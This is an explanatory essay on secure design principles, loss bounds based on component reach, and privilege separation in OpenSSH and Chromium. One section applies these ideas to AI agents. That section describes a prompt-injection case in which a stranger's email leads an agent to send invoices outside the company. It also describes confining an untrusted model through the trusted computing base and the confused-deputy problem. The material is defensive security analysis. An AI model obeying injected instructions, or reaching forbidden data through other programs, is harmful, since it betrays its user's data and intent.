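# Secure design principles as protection against unforeseen flaws in software and AI systems

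## Background: security when the flaws are unknown

Secure design principles are general rules for designing a computer system so that it has fewer flaws and so that undiscovered flaws do limited harm. The best-known list comes from a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Security engineers still cite the list, and researchers have recently begun applying it to AI agents, systems in which an AI model operates software on a person's behalf.

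A vulnerability is a flaw in a system's design, code or settings that lets someone do what the system's owner has forbidden. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of one. Once engineers know about a vulnerability, they can usually repair it, or at least watch for exploits of it. Secure design principles are meant for the time before that, when the defenders do not know the flaw exists.

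### The problem in 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses an airline as one of its first examples. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A privilege is a right to perform an operation or access an object, and in this example only the boarding agent has the privilege of printing the passenger list.

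A secure system aims to prevent all unauthorized use of its information, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "a negative kind of requirement". One attempt is enough to check that an airline's boarding agent can print the passenger list, but to show that a reservation agent can never obtain it, someone has to rule out every possible route, including those the designers never thought of. A proof of security would therefore have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

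Saltzer and Schroeder held that testing a protection mechanism on sample cases provides almost no information about whether it does what its makers claim. People doing their normal work rarely attempt access that should be denied, so a flaw that allows it can go unnoticed until someone tries. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that if the circuit that checks access fails, the failure may go unnoticed indefinitely for the same reason.

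When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, teams had already tried to break into many different general-purpose systems. In every case, they found that a user could write a program that obtained unauthorized access, even when the system's designers had treated security as an important goal. Researchers were working on methods for excluding flaws systematically, but none yet covered a large general-purpose system. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and offered their principles as the alternative.

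They claimed that the principles tend to reduce both the number of flaws and their seriousness. A small, simple design tends to have fewer flaws because there are fewer places to make a mistake and people can read all of it. Limiting what a program can access makes its flaws less serious. If a program can open only one file, a flaw in that program endangers only that file, whether the cause was a typing error, a malicious employee or an attack that nobody had heard of. This reasoning does not require a list of attacks, but it does require that the mechanism confining the program works. It is the basis of scenario-independent assurance, a justified claim about the limits of harm that holds however the failure began.

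### The eight principles

The shop door, audio cable and password examples in this list come from *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), a review by Richard Smith, a security consultant and textbook writer.

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design as simple and small as possible, so that people can inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. A shop's back door stays locked to outsiders at all times, and staff may open it from inside only in an emergency.
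- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A hotel that follows this rule checks a key card each time a guest uses it, and does not assume that yesterday's guest is still staying.
- Open design: let the protection rest on keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys held by different parties. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes.
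- Least privilege: give every program and every user only the privileges that the job needs. The military rule of "need-to-know" is the same idea applied to people.
- Least common mechanism: minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on. When two poorly shielded audio cables run in one bundle, a loud signal on one leaks into the other.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine. Passwords fail here, since experts have spent decades telling people not to reuse or share them and many people still do.

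Several of these rules affect how much of a system's hardware and software must work correctly for its protection to hold. Engineers later called this part the trusted computing base. It includes the reference monitor, the component that checks each access. In 1975 the trusted part of most systems was enormous. Saltzer and Schroeder complained that an "unreasonably large quantity" of system software ran without protection constraints and was so tangled with the essential mechanisms that certifying them became impossibly complex.

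They also described two rules from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One is work factor, which means comparing the resources needed to defeat a mechanism with those the attacker has. This is sometimes easy to calculate, as with four-letter passwords, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976. A person typing one every three seconds without a break would need about 16 days to try them all, while a machine trying a million a second would need less than half a second. But an attacker looking for a programming error has no list of combinations to work through, and nobody could reliably estimate how long the search would take.

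The other is compromise recording, which means keeping a reliable record of break-ins that the system fails to prevent. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works this way, because a thief has to damage the cabinet and the owner will see the damage. But a clever intruder in a computer can often erase the traces. Both ideas have been adopted more widely than their authors expected. Smith reports that most practitioners now embrace them, in the form of longer encryption keys and routine event logs.

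Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules--they serve best as warnings". A design that violates one has a symptom of possible trouble, and its designers should check that they have dealt with the trouble or that it does not matter.

A case of this kind had already come up in Multics, the shared computer system at MIT that Saltzer helped to build. Its designers believed in granting access by permission and never by exclusion, yet they let a file's owner open it to a whole project while shutting out one named member. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, acknowledged that this violated the rule and carried a risk of undetected errors. The team kept the feature because the alternative was to list every other member by name. So checking a system against the eight principles cannot prove whether it has a security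 hole. Any claim about how much harm a failure can do has to come from an argument about the particular system.

### From Multics to the textbooks

Many of the principles first took shape in Multics. According to the *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began designing it in 1965 and intended it to become a prototype public information utility serving many remote users at once. Such users would want to share some files and protect others. Saltzer records that controlled sharing was a goal in the initial specifications and influenced every stage of the design, including hardware changes.

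Saltzer's 1974 paper stated five principles, later called fail-safe defaults, complete mediation, open design, least privilege and psychological acceptability. The team put them into words only as the project went along, but they were still useful. Saltzer recalls that "a surprising number" of proposals had to be redesigned because they violated open design. The 1975 tutorial added economy of mechanism, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. The list came from engineering experience, much of it on one unusually careful project, rather than from a theory. The tutorial contains no measurements of how many flaws each principle prevents.

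According to Smith, most of the principles went into the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's standard for evaluating the security of computer systems, in the 1980s. The principles also spread to the design of security programming interfaces, the sets of functions through which programmers use encryption. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2024) traces the first such use to a 1995 software library.

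Later attempts to replace the list fared worse. *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of Smith's review, describes an international effort to agree on "generally accepted" principles, which ran out of money and did not prosper when another body revived it. It also describes a list of 33 engineering principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of them is to isolate systems open to the public from resources critical to the organization's mission, which a company that depends on internet sales has to ignore. The 1975 principles depend on far fewer assumptions about what a system is for, which probably helps explain why they have lasted better.

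Smith's main conclusion was that five of the principles on the list were thriving and three had been neglected. The five were least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. He thought economy of mechanism was neglected because vendors sell new features and every feature adds complexity. Complete mediation, in his view, did not suit networks in which firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of a decision and no single device has enough information to make all of it. He also thought people praised psychological acceptability but made their decisions based on cost.

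His evidence was a review of 12 textbooks, several curriculum standards and his own experience in the field, so "thriving" means that people still teach a principle and appeal to it, not that deployed systems follow it. As Smith observed, least common mechanism thrives partly by accident, because computers became so cheap that people stopped sharing them. His verdict on complete mediation looks less final than it did in 2012. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, includes complete mediation among its five principles for building secure AI agents.

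### A program that nobody has written

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it produces a request to search the mail, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the results. The model reads them and produces a second request, to write the summary to a file. Each request that the software carries out is a tool call.

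Suppose one of the emails comes from a stranger and tells the reader to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. A human assistant would see that the instruction did not come from the employer. In a common type of agent, however, the email's contents enter the model's input with the same authority as the user's own instruction, as *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains. If the agent is also allowed to send mail, the model may issue the tool call that sends the invoices. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads changes what the agent does against its user's wishes. It can happen even when the search, mail and file tools all work as their programmers intended.

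Threats are harder to anticipate in an AI agent than in conventional software. A developer builds a phone app for a fixed set of tasks, and a reviewer can study its code to see why it requests each permission. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that with an agent "there is no fixed program to analyze", because the agent in effect composes a new program for each request. Even the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different occasions. To anticipate every threat, a designer would have to consider every text that might reach the model and every sequence of tool calls that might follow. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for small designs so that reviewers could read the code line by line, but this is of little help with a model whose behaviour its developers often cannot fully interpret.

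They did, however, consider programs that users could not be sure were safe. In 1975 people borrowed programs from one another, and a borrowed program normally ran with all the borrower's privileges. The remedy was to run it in a separate compartment with access to only some of the borrower's data. This limited the damage a malicious or faulty program could do, without anyone having to predict its behavior. Many AI agents still lack that separation. In the agents that the 2026 "Claw-like" study examined, an add-on meant to look up a single configuration file can open everything the agent can.

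Opinions differ on how easily the rest of the list carries over. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents combine language models with traditional software and so inherit the concerns that led to the classical principles. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and presents its design as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting".

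Christodorescu and colleagues see more difficulties, beginning with the trusted computing base. In many agents the model is part of that base, because only its own refusal protects the invoices from the stranger's email. If a checker refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore moves the model out of the trusted computing base. Ordinary software then has to block the forbidden action, whether the cause is an attacker, a model's mistake or a model with aims of its own.

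That approach depends on the software recognizing forbidden actions. This is fairly straightforward with an email tool, because the request includes the recipient and the message. It is harder with browser agents, because many of them act through clicks and keystrokes. A checker that receives only the screen position of a click cannot determine whether the agent is opening a message or deleting it.

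## What can be guaranteed without a list of scenarios

Taking a model out of the trusted computing base is useful only if someone can then work out how much harm the model could still do. Safety engineers usually estimate this kind of harm by listing possible accidents. The 1975 principles allow another approach, which is to assume that an attacker already controls a component and add up the value of everything that component can access.

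### Listing what can go wrong

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as an answer to what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a set of triplets (s_i, p_i, x_i), where s_i is a scenario such as a pipe break, p_i is its probability and x_i is the damage it does. The risk is the whole set. An analyst can sort the triplets by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which gives the chance of suffering at least any given amount of damage. A 2025 Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis still characterizes risk this way, citing Kaplan and Garrick.

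A list of scenarios can contain only what its writer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention some people who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox in Los Angeles. Before he found out, the man would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk.

Critics had made a similar point about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants. They said that the true list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a criticism of the method but not as a reason against building reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a line labelled "other" to the table, to cover all scenarios not listed elsewhere. An analyst can estimate the probability of this category with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a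 probability given new evidence. Some evidence is always available, because the analyst knows that none of these scenarios has happened yet. Any that had would already be on the list.

A record of operation without any unlisted scenarios gives some evidence of how often they occur. If they occurred in 3% of years, the chance of going 100 years without one would be only about 5%, so a century without one suggests that the true rate is lower. But the record doesn't show how much damage such an event would do, and Kaplan and Garrick offer no method for estimating the damage in their "other" category, which covers unlisted scenarios. The record is also weaker evidence where attackers are involved, because attacks can become more frequent once someone publishes a new method.

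### Bounding the loss by reach

The design argument leaves the cause blank and concentrates on the damage. Take component i of a system and assume that an attacker controls it completely, by whatever route. Its reach, R_i, is everything the attacker could then read, change or cause, including through requests that other components honour. Write v(R_i) for the total value of what lies within that reach. Then the loss from component i is bounded by

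L_i ≤ v(R_i)

This supplies the figure missing from the "other" line. An unlisted scenario that takes over only component i, whatever it is, cannot cause a loss greater than v(R_i).

*Beyond Good and Evil* (Juglaret, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2016) makes this kind of reasoning exact for programs divided into components with fixed privileges. It defines a guarantee that must hold whichever components an attacker captures, since nobody can predict which ones contain an exploitable flaw. For a program with three components, the guarantee must cover all eight combinations of captured and uncaptured components. Developers can then work out what stays safe if a particular component is captured. In a web browser, capturing one tab need not disrupt the others if the connections between them are narrow enough, but if an attacker captures the browser's central part, nothing else is safe.

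Juglaret and colleagues treated a component as captured from the start if other components could corrupt it by sending it bad input. This rule is simple but very pessimistic. Large C or C++ programs almost always contain such flaws, so many of their components would get no guarantee. Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues therefore extended the guarantee in *When Good Components Go Bad* (2018) so that each component stays protected until an attacker captures it.

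Abate and colleagues give the example of a small program that answers requests. A parsing component reads each request, a processing component prepares and sends the answer, and a checking component confirms that the data in it are valid. The designer wants every answer to match a request that really arrived and to contain only valid data. An attacker who takes over the parsing component can invent requests, so answers no longer have to match real ones, but the processing component still runs its own code and sends only valid data. An attacker who takes over the processing component can violate both requirements, which makes it the component most worth strengthening or splitting. This analysis doesn't require describing any particular attack, because Abate and colleagues assume that any operation the programming language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, gives the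 attacker control of the whole component. Many such errors are harmless in practice, but assuming the worst avoids having to determine which ones.

Moving from one takeover to a year of operation requires probabilities. Let p_i be the chance that an attacker takes over component i during the year, p_T the chance that the mechanism enforcing the boundaries fails, and V the value of everything in the system. Then the expected loss satisfies

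E[L] ≤ Σ p_i v(R_i) + p_T V

In a year when the mechanism holds, the loss is at most the sum of the reaches of the components that failed. If an attack spreads from one component to another, the sum includes the reaches of both. In a year when the mechanism fails, the loss is at most V. Averaging over these possibilities gives the formula. It holds whether the components fail independently or all at once, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

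*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) represents nearly the same quantity as an area in a table. The table has a row for each program or user and a column for each asset, and a cell is filled in if that program or user can access that asset. If each row's height is the chance that its program or user is corrupted, and each column's width is the damage that could be done through its asset, the filled area approximates the system's exposure to attack. The trusted computing base can access every asset, so its whole row is filled, and the area of that row corresponds to p_T V. Miller and colleagues did not draw the table to scale, because they considered the necessary knowledge "largely inaccessible".

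The formula also requires three assumptions. Asset values must be additive, so that losing two assets together does no more harm than the sum of the harms from losing each alone. Each component's reach must include everything that other components will do at its request. And no asset can be one that is exposed only when two components are compromised together.

### A worked example

Suppose an online shop has assets worth 100 in total and runs three programs, one for product photos, one for customer messages and one for orders.

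| What fails | Chance in a year | Most it can cost | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo program | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Message program | 0.10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Order program | 0.10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Enforcing mechanism | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 6.0 |

Suppose instead that each program can reach everything, as often happens when all programs run with the same user's rights, and that any takeover causes the full loss of 100. If failures are independent, the chance that nothing fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.722. The expected loss is then about 27.8, more than four times the bound for the divided shop.

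Much of that advantage comes from assuming that the programs are taken over independently. If all three share a faulty library and are always taken over together, the only threats to the undivided shop are that joint takeover and a failure of the mechanism, and its expected loss is 10.9. The bound for the divided shop is still 6.0, so dividing the shop still helps, but by less than a factor of two.

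The worst-case losses can be calculated without probabilities. As long as the mechanism holds, an attacker who takes over one program can cause a loss of at most 30, and one who takes over all three can cause a loss of at most 50. The remaining 50 is out of reach. The worst-case loss can also change while the expected loss stays the same. If the shop splits the order program into two halves with a reach of 15 each, the worst loss from a single takeover falls from 30 to 15. But if each half is as easy to capture as the whole was, the two halves together still contribute 3.0 to the expected loss.

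Unlike the worst case, the expected loss depends on an estimated probability, p_T. Few systems have a record long enough to support the figure of 0.01, and if the true figure is 0.05, the bound rises from 6.0 to 10.0. An attacker who has captured the photo program will probably attack the enforcing mechanism next, so p_T has to be the chance that the mechanism fails when hostile programs are already running inside the system.

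Even with perfect estimates, a single average hides how large the possible losses are. A 10% chance of losing 30 and a 3% chance of losing 100 both contribute 3.0 to the expected loss, but the shop might survive losing 30 and not survive losing 100. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason, and preferred "probability and consequence". A designer who reports the expected loss should also report the worst-case figures.

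### Where the unknown has gone

The argument still depends on assumptions about the mechanism, the reach and the value of the assets, and these may be wrong because we do not know every possible attack.

Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research works on dividing programs into compartments and analyzed 61 deployed systems. Every approach relied on a trusted computing base, which typically includes the processor. Some hardware flaws let data cross the boundaries that the processor is supposed to enforce. Mathematically verifying the kernel, the core of an operating system, can lower p_T, but the proof normally assumes that the hardware works correctly. Even Abate and colleagues, who gave a machine-checked proof for the compiler down to an abstract machine, had not yet verified either of the two layers that would enforce the same boundaries in ordinary machine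 code.

Reach is hard to establish because permissions can change and programs act for one another. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether he has permission now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Miller and colleagues distinguished permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes whatever a program can cause through intermediaries. An AI agent that cannot open the invoices itself may still get them by asking a file program that can. Security engineers call such a file program a confused deputy because it misuses its own privileges on someone else's behalf. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that researchers test their assumptions about attackers against both confused deputies and hardware limitations. If an analyst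 overlooks one of these routes, v(R_i) and the bound will both be too low.

The ban on jointly held assets conflicts with another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, which creates assets that open only with two keys. Suppose the shop puts 40 of its unreachable 50 behind two keys, one held by the message program and the other by the order program. Neither program can reach the asset alone, but an attacker who captures both can. The formula then needs an extra term, 40 times the chance that both are captured. If the takeovers are independent, that chance is 0.01 and the bound rises to 6.4. If the same flaw opens both programs, the chance is 0.10 and the bound rises to 10.0. Two keys are still better than one, but somebody must also estimate the chance of a joint failure.

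Values may fail to add up for a similar reason. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the possibility that someone could work out hidden information from permitted statistics, such as averages taken from a confidential file. Suppose one program holds the average salary of ten people and another holds the average for nine of them. Neither average reveals much on its own, but together they reveal the tenth person's salary. Other things within reach are hard to value at all, such as a mail program's ability to send any message, however damaging, in the company's name.

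These gaps are serious, but easier to work on than an endless list of attacks. A reviewer can read the file program's code to see which requests it carries out.

### What could count against a design principle

The remaining worry is that no evidence might be able to refute the advice to follow the principles. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, pointed out that people can observe a system being broken but never observe it being secure, since the attack that breaks it may come tomorrow. Observation therefore cannot refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this does not show that longer passwords are unnecessary.

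Claims that a measure merely improves security have the same problem if nobody says when the improvement should appear. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack is rare, a difference might show up only after millions of users have been observed for several years. Herley complains that people can always cite new attacks as a reason to add a measure, but can never cite evidence that rules one out. Useless measures therefore accumulate, and nobody can rank the useful ones. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly in how important they considered various pieces of advice for users.

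Herley's argument applies to the design principles if they are presented as necessary, as in "A system without least privilege is insecure." But he accepts that an observation can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient. The bound is the claim that restricting the order program to certain assets is sufficient, given the stated assumptions, to keep the loss from its capture below 30. One incident in which an attacker captured only that program and took 60 would refute the bound and show that the mechanism, the account of the program's reach or the valuation was wrong.

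Herley also suggested a partial remedy for claims of improvement: stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For least privilege, the condition is that an attacker controls the component. Testers can create this condition by replacing the component with hostile code, so they do not have to wait for a rare attack. If the hostile code gets outside its stated reach, the bound is false.

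The case for least privilege would also be weaker more generally if real takeovers caused losses at least as large in systems with restricted components as in comparable systems without them. Researchers could also count how many of the flaws discovered after a design was finished would have been contained by its boundaries. If the number was low, the designers had put the boundaries in the wrong places. Dividing a program adds code and connections, which could make its parts easier to capture. In the shop, the chance of capturing each program would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.54 before the bound reached the undivided version's 27.8.

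The same arithmetic gives a rough ranking of measures. Halving the reach of the order program lowers the bound by 1.5, halving p_T lowers it by 0.5, and halving the reach of the photo program lowers it by 0.25. The ranking is only as good as the estimates, which Miller and colleagues doubted anyone could obtain. Still, engineers who disagree about the ranking can at least identify which estimate they dispute.

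Part of Herley's objection still holds. The bound assumes that an attacker can capture the component, and he showed that no observation can refute an assumption about what attackers can do. If nobody ever captures the photo program, the effort spent confining it was wasted, and we could not learn this from the bound.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. An escape from a confined component is a useful counterexample because it identifies an assumption to repair. But such repairs mostly add protections, which is the one-way accumulation that Herley complained about. To justify removing a protection, someone has to compare the effects of a takeover with and without that protection.

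## Splitting a program into isolated parts

A designer can lower the bound in the previous section by reducing what the most exposed component can reach. Privilege separation does this by splitting one program into parts with different privileges. Despite the similar name, it is different from separation of privilege, the two-key rule. The best-documented example of privilege separation is OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to other computers over the internet.

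### How OpenSSH divides a login

The OpenSSH server, sshd, reads data from anyone who connects, before verifying who they are. It also opens terminals, proves the server's identity with a secret key and starts programs for whichever user logs in. On Unix systems those jobs require root, the account with full control of the system. Originally one process did all of this for each connection, so a mistake in the code that read network data could let a stranger gain root access.

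A sandbox restricts what a program can do to the rest of the system. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) pointed out in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that a sandbox around the whole server cannot detect whether a user has logged in. It therefore has to allow everything a logged-in user may do, and an attacker who takes over the server can do all of it too.

Provos and colleagues therefore divided the server. For each connection, a process called the monitor keeps root privileges and starts a child process that gives them up. The child takes a user identity that nothing else uses, and the only part of the file system it can access is an empty directory that it cannot write to. It starts reading from the network only after these restrictions are in place. The operating system keeps the two processes out of each other's memory, so an attacker who takes over the child does not automatically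 control the monitor.

The child still needs some privileged operations, and it must request each one from the monitor. The monitor accepts only the requests listed in a table, which changes as the login proceeds.

| Stage | What the child may request |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on encryption keys | Suitable numbers for the key exchange, once, and a signature, once |
| Naming the user | Whether the user name is valid, once |
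| Proving identity | Whether a password, key or other proof is correct |
| After login | Numbers and signatures for new encryption keys, and a terminal |

If the child makes a request that the table does not allow at that stage, the monitor shuts down. An attacker who controls the child therefore cannot ask for a terminal before logging in or try unusual requests until one works.

The signature request lets the child use the server's private key without holding it. To prove the server's identity, sshd uses this key to sign a digest of the values it has just exchanged with the client. The child sends the digest to the monitor, which returns the signature, and no request in the table returns the key. An attacker who captures the child before login can therefore request one signature but not the key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server until somebody replaced the key. The developers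 continue to limit the signing service. In an August 2026 release, OpenSSH (2026) restricted each key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its other keys.

Password checks work similarly. The child passes the password the client typed to the monitor, which returns only whether it is correct, so the child never reads the password database.

After a successful login, the child should have the user's own privileges, but Unix does not let an unprivileged process change its identity. The child therefore packs up its encryption keys, counters and unprocessed data, passes them to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new process under the user's identity, which unpacks most of the data so that anything an attacker has corrupted does not harm the monitor. Attackers can still target the data passed between processes, and in July 2026 OpenSSH (2026) introduced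 stricter checks on it.

### What the division contained

To split OpenSSH into isolated parts, Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of its 44,000 lines of code and added about 3,000. Logging in took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Transferring a 10-megabyte file also took about as long as before.

After the split, 67.7% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of newly discovered errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. They acknowledged that this estimate, which assumes that errors are spread evenly over the code, was rough.

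They also considered five real flaws that could have given an attacker root. One was an arithmetic error in a function meant to detect attacks. Another was in zlib, a separate project's compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. A third was in the code for one method of authenticating users. The other two affected users who had already logged in. In the divided version, the faulty code would have run without root in all five cases, and an attacker exploiting either of the last two would have gained only the privileges the logged-in user already had.

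Two of the five flaws were discovered after the team had split the program, so the team could not have designed the split around them. That makes them better evidence than the other three. But five flaws are a small sample. If errors were spread evenly over the code, there would be about a 14% chance of all five falling in the unprivileged part. Provos and colleagues also judged each case by where the flaw lay in the code, which shows that an attacker would have started in the unprivileged child process but doesn't show that the attacker would have been confined to it.

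### A flaw on the privileged side

Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes a flaw in the privileged third of sshd's code that let someone without an account run programs as root on many Linux systems (CVE-2024-6387). If a client does not log in within two minutes, sshd interrupts what it is doing, writes a log entry and closes the connection. The logging code was not safe to run at an arbitrary moment, and an attacker who timed the interruption well could take over the process. The division did not help because the privileged part had no sandbox around it.

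The attack was slow. On a 32-bit system in the laboratory, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to get the timing right, which took three to four hours. Gaining root took six to eight hours, because Qualys also had to guess a memory address and was right only half the time. When OpenSSH (2024) announced the fix, nobody had demonstrated the attack on the 64-bit systems that most servers use. The developers had already fixed the same flaw in 2006, but a change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the line that prevented it.

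The flaw described in Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* was, according to that report, the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. That is a good record, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to privilege separation, because Qualys also praised the general quality of the code, and nobody ran a version without privilege separation over the same period for comparison.

A second flaw, disclosed a week later, gives a closer comparison. *Re: CVE-2024-6387* (Solar Designer, 2024) reports the same kind of timing error in a version of OpenSSH modified by Red Hat, a Linux company. This error was in the unprivileged child, so an attacker would gain a process with few privileges instead of one with all of them. Solar Designer, a pseudonymous security researcher, considered its immediate impact lower for that reason. The comparison is still imperfect because nobody had tried to exploit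 the second flaw, and he warned that it might be the easier of the two to exploit in some situations.

The developers also divided sshd further. Damien Miller (2024) announced the first step in *Splitting sshd* on 17 May 2024, two days before Qualys first contacted the developers, so Qualys's report did not prompt the change. He moved the code that waits for new connections into a small separate program, which no longer needs to understand the SSH protocol. A second program starts afresh for each connection. The repair moved the unsafe logging into the waiting program, which can do it at a safe moment. The same release removed the remaining support for turning privilege separation off.

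The same developer set out the remaining steps in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (Miller, 2024). Until then, the child process had started as a copy of the monitor, so it inherited the contents and layout of the monitor's memory. Miller wanted each part to be a separate program that inherited nothing and shared little code with the others. In April 2025, OpenSSH moved the login code into its own program, which leaves memory once the login is complete (OpenSSH, 2025).

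Some privileged code still has to handle what strangers send. In the versions that Qualys attacked, the child parsed a user's public key and then passed it to the monitor, which parsed it again. The August 2026 release rejects keys of forbidden types before parsing them, so strangers can reach less of the parsing code.

The same release notes report many security bugs found by AI models or people using them. In several cases, a researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already reported, so the developers concluded that attackers could probably find such bugs too and began releasing fixes more often. If attackers are finding flaws faster, they will also compromise components more often before a fix arrives, and limits on what each component can access will matter more.

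### Splitting a web browser

A web browser runs programs from every site its user visits. In 2008 most browsers ran them all in a single process with all the user's rights, so an attacker who exploited a flaw could read the user's files or install software. Getting someone to visit a malicious site was cheap. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis put the cost of a web address and a valid certificate at about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

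Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google built Chrome, has two main parts. The rendering engine turns web pages into images and runs in a sandbox. The browser kernel stores passwords and cookies, connects to the network and interacts with the operating system. Barth and colleagues put most of the parsing in the rendering engine, because parsers had caused many past flaws. For the same reason, the browser kernel downloads a site's small icon but sends it to the rendering engine for decoding, and receives a plain grid of pixels in return.

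To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined the flaws disclosed over the previous year in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari, and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of 129 flaws, 87 would have been in the rendering engine. The most serious flaws, of which there were 54, let an attacker run any program they choose. The sandbox would have confined 38 of them, or about 70%.

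A further 11 of the 54 would have been in the browser kernel. Eight of these came from passing poorly checked values to the operating system. The browser kernel then acts as a confused deputy, misusing rights that it needs. Barth and colleagues judged that more sandboxing would not have stopped these eight, and concluded that their two-part design already provided most of the security that sandboxing could offer.

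The researchers worked at Google and were assessing their own design, using flaws from browsers built differently. They acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure of security. The result also depends on which attacks they set out to prevent: installing software, recording keystrokes in other programs and stealing files. They did not set out to prevent attacks by one website on another, and an attacker who captured the rendering engine could still take the cookies for every site and read every password stored in the browser. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's rights, because existing websites depended on this.

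Over the next decade, people put more of their private data on websites. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could reach that data, so the original boundary protected a smaller share of what people valued. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google responded by restricting each rendering process to a single website. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the page and the advertisement now run in separate processes. The browser's main process passes messages between them and controls which cookies and passwords each can access. It can't rely on what a rendering process reports about itself, because an attacker who controls that process could impersonate any site.

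Splitting OpenSSH took about 3,000 new lines of code, while Site Isolation took almost 450,000, mostly because a browser has to keep working with existing websites. Site Isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Google turned it on for all sites on desktop computers, but on Android only for sites that users log into. This saves memory on phones while still protecting the sites where a stolen cookie is most valuable to an attacker.

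Compatibility also left gaps in Site Isolation. Reis and colleagues let pages from different addresses within example.com share a process, because up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that may require it. Pages can also still load images and scripts from other sites, as the web has always allowed. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov as saying that the team had recently fixed ways around Site Isolation in several features, including payments and offline page storage. Each feature had given a compromised process another way to make requests, and the team had to find and check every such route.

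### Spectre and the processor that everyone shares

While Google was building Site Isolation, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of processor flaws. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing its own operations, and so learn data it isn't allowed to read. A script on a web page can do this, and Chromium's *Site Isolation* explains that the attack works even if the browser has no bugs.

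Browser makers first responded by giving scripts less precise clocks. The Hacker News (2021) called such measures a "band-aid" that could not stop every variant. It also reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had concluded that only separate processes could provide the necessary protection.

The 1975 rule of least common mechanism gives a reason to isolate parts of a program: anything that several users share is a possible path between them. Two websites in one rendering process share its memory, and software checks in the rendering engine normally stop one from reading the other's data. Spectre gets around those checks because the processor may read the data before the check is complete. If the sites are in separate processes, an attacker who reads all the memory of his own process finds little that belongs to anyone else.

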